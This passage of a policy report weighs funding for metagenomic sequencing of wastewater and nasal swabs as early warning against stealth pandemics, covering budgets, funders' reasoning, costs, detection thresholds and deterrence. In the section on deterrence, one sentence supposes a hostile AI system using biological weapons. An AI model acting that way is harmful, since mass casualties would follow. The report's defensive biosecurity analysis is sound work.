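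In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee backed the full amount requested for Biothreat Radar. R&D World reported that the committee passed its bill by 34 votes to 28, along party lines. The Senate committee still had to write its own version, and the two chambers would then have to agree on a final budget. Even if Congress approves the full amount, the money will go to CDC's existing programmes, and the NAO would have to compete for any contracts.

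### Other public spending

Other American efforts have been small. Grimm surveyed them in rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* and found no government programme that used metagenomic sequencing at scale. The Defense Department had a project to look for engineered pathogens in wastewater from military bases. The federal agency that funds medical countermeasures had spent $3–4 million on metagenomic tools. Grimm partly blamed CDC's structure, since many of its units each deal with one known pathogen and none has an obvious reason to pay for a test that covers all of those pathogens.

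The European Union had committed €24 million, but for a rapid test to use on patients rather than for monitoring whole populations.

Britain has a closer equivalent to the NAO in PRISM, a wastewater programme run by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). It covers about 25 million people in England and uses sampling sites set up to look for polio. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) announced £3 million for PRISM's next phase from the government's Integrated Security Fund. Much of PRISM's work still involves testing for known pathogens such as norovirus, influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19, and the results show only whether each one is present. The programme is also trying a method that doesn't need a list of pathogens to look for, so part of the £3 million may pay for the kind of detection that the NAO does.

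The British government has committed much more money to biosecurity research involving AI. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government committed £100 million to a new laboratory in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models rather than cash.

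## Why did funders think early warning by sequencing was worth paying for?

Donors have published very little about why they chose the NAO, but more about why they want early warning in general. Most of the case that sequencing can provide early warning comes from the NAO itself. There is good evidence that existing tests leave gaps, but much less evidence about how early sequencing would raise an alarm.

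### What the funders published

Open Philanthropy gives little reasoning on its grant pages. *SecureBio — Pathogen Early Warning Project* gives only one reason, that early-warning systems are "an important tool" in preparing for pandemics. For the $4 million general-support grant, Open Philanthropy wrote only that SecureBio develops technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics.

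In early 2022, Alley and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the funder's biosecurity programme, put an "early detection center" first on their list in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*. They imagined a small team sequencing samples from volunteer travellers, and thought that even 100 random samples a day could make a big difference in some scenarios. They estimated that it would cost less than $50 million a year. They expected governments to neglect the idea because health authorities don't look for threats designed to evade tests for particular pathogens.

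Snyder-Beattie gave a fuller argument in October 2025, in *The four pillars*. He thinks any list of threats will be incomplete, so defences should exploit what every pathogen has to do. A pathogen has to enter the body, so physical barriers work against it. To cause a catastrophe, it also has to spread widely, which makes it detectable. Detection is one of his four pillars, alongside protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, and rapidly developed medicines. He wants the world to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, so the alarm has to come when about 0.1% of people have been infected. He thought early programmes could probably manage this by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year.

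Detection ranked lower when the same team invited applications the following spring. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), the core categories were suppressing transmission (with respirators and air filters, for example), safeguards for risky technologies, policy work, and field-building. Metagenomic detection was one of six areas outside the core, where the team was "much less likely to fund proposals". Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year and wanted to spend faster because of advances in AI, so a lack of money doesn't explain the lower ranking. The call was for new proposals, so it doesn't show that the funder had lost confidence in the NAO. The team also invited proposals to advocate for sustained government funding of detection, which suggests that Coefficient Giving expected governments to pay for a full system.

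The OpenAI Foundation's published reason is that AI could help attackers create many different kinds of biological threat. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the foundation will therefore prioritise defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. He wants investment in prevention, detection and defence, and compares the task to creating the fire departments and electrical codes that made earlier technologies safe. This is a reason to fund the whole field, but Zaremba doesn't say why detection should get money ahead of respirators or clean air, which he also lists.

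A third funder, the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, offered up to $5 million for detection research in July 2026. Its call, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, gives familiar reasons (falling prices, and the weakness of tests that need a known target), but its list of unsolved problems is more useful. SecureBio helped develop the call and Coefficient Giving has funded Blueprint, so it isn't an independent endorsement of the NAO's approach.

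The Nucleic Acid Observatory made more specific claims in its 2024 appeal, telling donors that early detection could avert the worst of a stealth pandemic and would discourage attackers. By August 2026, SecureBio was emphasizing AI more. It reported that the leading models now outscored every human expert it had tested, with each expert tested in their own specialty.

### Is a stealth pathogen plausible?

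HIV shows that a virus can spread unnoticed for a long time. Severe symptoms typically take eight to ten years to appear, and the virus had circulated for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s. HIV spreads slowly, but the NAO fears a pathogen that has a long silent period and also spreads rapidly, a combination nobody has seen so far.

There is some evidence that people would try to build terrible weapons. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie pointed to the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of scientists and worked on contagious diseases even though such weapons could easily have hurt the Soviet Union too. That makes an irrational attack more plausible, but it is little evidence about whether an attack would be stealthy.

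The NAO expected donors' biggest doubt to be how likely such an attack was, and admitted that it had no reliable estimate. It cited a range of 0.28% to 13% a year, which applies only once credible blueprints for a stealth pathogen are public. If the annual risk stayed constant after that, the chance of at least one such pandemic within ten years would be between about 3% and 75%. The range comes from *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a 2023 paper that SecureBio lists among its publications, so the estimate isn't independent.

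The NAO replies that the potential harm is enormous and few people are working on the problem. Even a 0.28% annual chance of such a pandemic would justify spending a few million dollars if it could kill hundreds of millions of people and the system had a reasonable chance of limiting it. The NAO can also search its stored data for earlier traces of any new pathogen once scientists publish its genome, as it could have done for COVID-19 in January 2020.

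### Would existing tests miss it?

Natural mutations have already made PCR tests miss viruses they were designed to find. Alessandro Zulli, who used to design PCR tests for a wastewater programme at Stanford, describes several cases in SecureBio's *Metagenomics*. One strain of mpox had lost the stretch of genome that the standard test targeted. The outbreak began in September 2023, researchers identified the strain in January 2024, and nobody published a validated PCR test for it until that August.

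The other cases are less alarming. When a mutation hid part of the COVID-19 virus from a common test in late 2020, the test could still detect its two other targets, and the pattern of failure helped British scientists track the new variant. In the summer of 2025, a general influenza PCR test on Californian sewage showed a large spike, while tests for five subtypes were negative. Sequencing identified the subtype, but only after PCR had detected the spike. At least one existing test will often detect a virus from a known family, but they might all miss one from a wholly unfamiliar family.

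The other safeguard is doctors, who notice clusters of strange illness and send samples for sequencing. In Wuhan, scientists using this system had sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster. But the system depends on patients having unusual symptoms, and a stealth pathogen wouldn't cause those until too late.

### Can sequencing find it?

Sequencing can find known viruses in sewage without looking for them specifically. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples from the NAO's partner network. Trends in the sequencing data tracked PCR and clinical data for COVID-19, influenza A and RSV, another common respiratory virus. The network also detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle. CDC, the Illinois and Chicago health departments, and two private backers, Inkfish and Heart of Racing,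 supported parts of the work in addition to Coefficient Giving. These other funders may not have supported it as a defence against engineered pandemics.

Sequencing results agree only moderately with those of other methods. A review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, summarises a study of 78 weekly samples with about 1.1 billion reads each. In that study, sequencing counts for the COVID-19 virus accounted for between 42% and 47% of the variation in measurements from a more precise form of PCR. The study also found that influenza C, which few laboratories test for, was dominant one winter.

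According to *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, researchers in one sewage study could assign fewer than 0.6% of their reads to viruses, even after removing solids and bacteria. Most of the detectable viruses infect bacteria or plants rather than people. Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that filtering out bacteria could also cause the laboratory to miss a dangerous bacterium that looked much like a harmless one.

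None of these finds involved the hardest case, a virus unlike anything in the databases. Blueprint Biosecurity notes that detecting even a new relative of a known pathogen still requires individual assembly and interpretation, and that many existing tools were designed for samples from single patients. AI might make detection harder by helping an attacker disguise a pathogen. Snyder-Beattie hopes that defenders will have the advantage, since it is generally easier to check something than to create it. That is plausible when the defender has a complete genome, but the NAO usually starts with a few short fragments, which contain much less information to check.

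### What does early detection cost?

At the April 2025 price that the Nucleic Acid Observatory gave, just under $1,000 per billion read pairs, a year of its planned three runs a week would cost at most:

3 runs × 25 billion × 52 weeks = 3.9 trillion read pairs, or $3.9 million

The NAO's own costs imply about $2.8 million. Yield probably explains part of the gap. The NAO assumed in its simulations that a run would produce about 20 billion read pairs, which lowers the upper limit to $3.1 million. At the price the NAO had assumed two years earlier, the full 3.9 trillion would have cost about $31 million.

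The NAO estimated that, at this cost, it would typically flag a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it.

| Estimate | Sequencing cost a year | Infected by the time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, existing scale | $470,000 | Probably most people |
| November 2024, one run a week | $940,000 | 1–3% |
| April 2025, three runs a week | $2.8–3.9 million | About 2% |

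These are all model estimates, and they don't fit together neatly. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) gives the basic relationship:

sequencing needed per week ∝ (r + β) × K ÷ (b × c)

Here *r* is how fast infections grow, *β* is how fast people recover, *K* is the number of viral reads needed to raise an alarm, *b* is how strongly an infection shows up in the sample, and *c* is the share of people who have been infected by the time the alarm is raised. The NAO has to sequence twice as much to halve *c*.

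By that rule, doubling the budget alone could not move detection from when "most people" had been infected to when 1–3% had. Running the machine weekly would help by shortening the wait between samples, and the existing pilot may have been sequencing less than its budget suggests. Tripling the sequencing again should have cut the figure to about 1% or lower, but the NAO's 2025 estimate was 2%. The NAO had either become more pessimistic or used different assumptions.

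In *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, Kaufman and Rice (2024) asked readers not to take the simulator's results too seriously, because they knew many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten. Kaufman still relied on it heavily when deciding what to work on. A later revision used better data and corrected one estimate upward. With one sequencing run a week, the typical share of people who had caught an influenza-like virus before the alarm tripled from 0.84% to 2.5%. The share was above 5.7% in a quarter of the simulated outbreaks and above 14% in a tenth.

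Nasal swabs may be better value than wastewater. In late 2024 the NAO estimated that swabs were about five times as sensitive for the same money, whereas Kaufman and Rice had estimated only about twice as sensitive in April 2024. Swabs come from the place where respiratory viruses grow, so one infected person is easier to detect, but the samplers have to reach somebody who is infected at the time.

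The published tests mostly concern the model's inputs. The most thorough is a study by the NAO team, whose later publication in a medical journal SecureBio announced in *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*. Open Philanthropy and the Musk Foundation paid for it, with the Musk Foundation's money going to MIT. The researchers combined health data on sixteen viruses with four sets of wastewater data. They could make reasonably precise estimates for nine viruses, and found that the strength of the signal at a given level of infection varied about a millionfold between them. For some viruses it also varied a thousandfold between wastewater studies. In the preprint, they estimated that detection at 1% would cost an average of $19,000 a year for a virus like norovirus and $2.9 million for one like SARS-CoV-2. Any single percentage for "a new virus" therefore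 depends mainly on which virus the new one turns out to resemble.

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that detection at 1% was "not very good, to be clear", although it could still help against a stealthy pathogen. Moving from 2% to his target of 0.1% would take twenty times as much sequencing, or $56–78 million a year at 2025 prices. That is within his $100 million budget, but the estimate excludes staff and sample collection. It also covers only the monitored places, and a virus that started elsewhere could be widespread before it reached them.

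### Would the warning come in time?

For familiar diseases, monitoring sewage gives only a little extra notice. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System* compared wastewater data with COVID-19 cases in 281 American counties. The wastewater data showed the start of outbreaks four to six days before case counts did, but gave hardly any notice of peaks. Monitoring should give much more notice of a stealth pathogen, since there might be no cases to count for months or years.

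The NAO needed fourteen days to process a sample, which is a serious problem if the pathogen spreads quickly. If infections double every three days, they grow about 25-fold in fourteen days. If the decisive sample came from a city where 0.1% of people had been infected, 2.5% would have been infected by the time anyone read the result. With a three-day turnaround, the figure would be 0.2%. For a pathogen that doubles every ten days, infections would grow less than threefold during the fourteen-day wait. SecureBio accepts the objection, and wrote in August 2026 that it still had to show that detection could be fast enough to give meaningful protection. The network's fastest time by March 2026 was seven days, for a measles detection (SecureBio 2026).

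Even a month's notice would not be enough to make a vaccine. Snyder-Beattie noted that one COVID-19 variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks, while the global goal is to develop a new vaccine in 100 days. In his plan, people respond to a warning from metagenomic sequencing by putting on respirators and staying at home while scientists work on a cure. He doesn't expect the sequencing to contain outbreaks.

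An early warning only works if the authorities believe it. In 2022 officials in England found poliovirus in London's sewage and the government responded immediately, according to Cooke in *Preparing for the unknown*. But polio is a known disease with a vaccine. When Zulli's former team detected measles, health officials called the detections "not actionable" because the test couldn't distinguish an infection from a recent vaccination. Sequencing can make that distinction, but it can't easily show that an unknown virus is dangerous when nobody is visibly ill. The NAO told donors in 2024 that it shared this concern and was working on plans to validate warnings and act on them.

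### Would it deter attackers?

The NAO argued that the best way to stop someone from creating a stealth pandemic is to make success too unlikely to be worth the effort and risk. Snyder-Beattie has made a similar point about defences in general, and thinks they might even discourage a hostile AI system from using biological weapons. Neither offers evidence that detection has deterred anyone, which would be hard to find because deterred attacks usually can't be observed.

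Deterrence also requires attackers to know about the system and expect it to work. A pilot in a few dozen places, with a two-week delay, probably wouldn't deter many of them. A better system might only persuade an attacker to rely on speed instead of stealth. That would still help, since existing health systems are better at noticing fast outbreaks of obvious illness, but not as much as preventing the attack.

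### Would masks and clean air be better buys?

Some people who share the funders' fears would spend the money elsewhere. *Focus on broad and passive defense technologies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that early detection only gives people more time to respond, so more people should work on protective equipment, air filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light. These work whatever the pathogen is. A detection system costs money every year and protects nobody by itself, whereas Snyder-Beattie's preferred respirator lasts about twenty years in storage.

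Detection would also do nothing against mirror bacteria, one of the threats that worries him most. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. He thinks no early-warning system would be needed to notice them, because the damage to people, animals and forests would be obvious.

His answer to the objection is that people won't wear respirators against a threat they don't know exists. This is convincing for a stealth pathogen, but it means the value of detection depends on somebody having bought the respirators. He estimated that 30 million respirators for essential American workers would cost less than $500 million, or about $17 each. At that price, the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million would have bought about a million, or about 3% of that stockpile.
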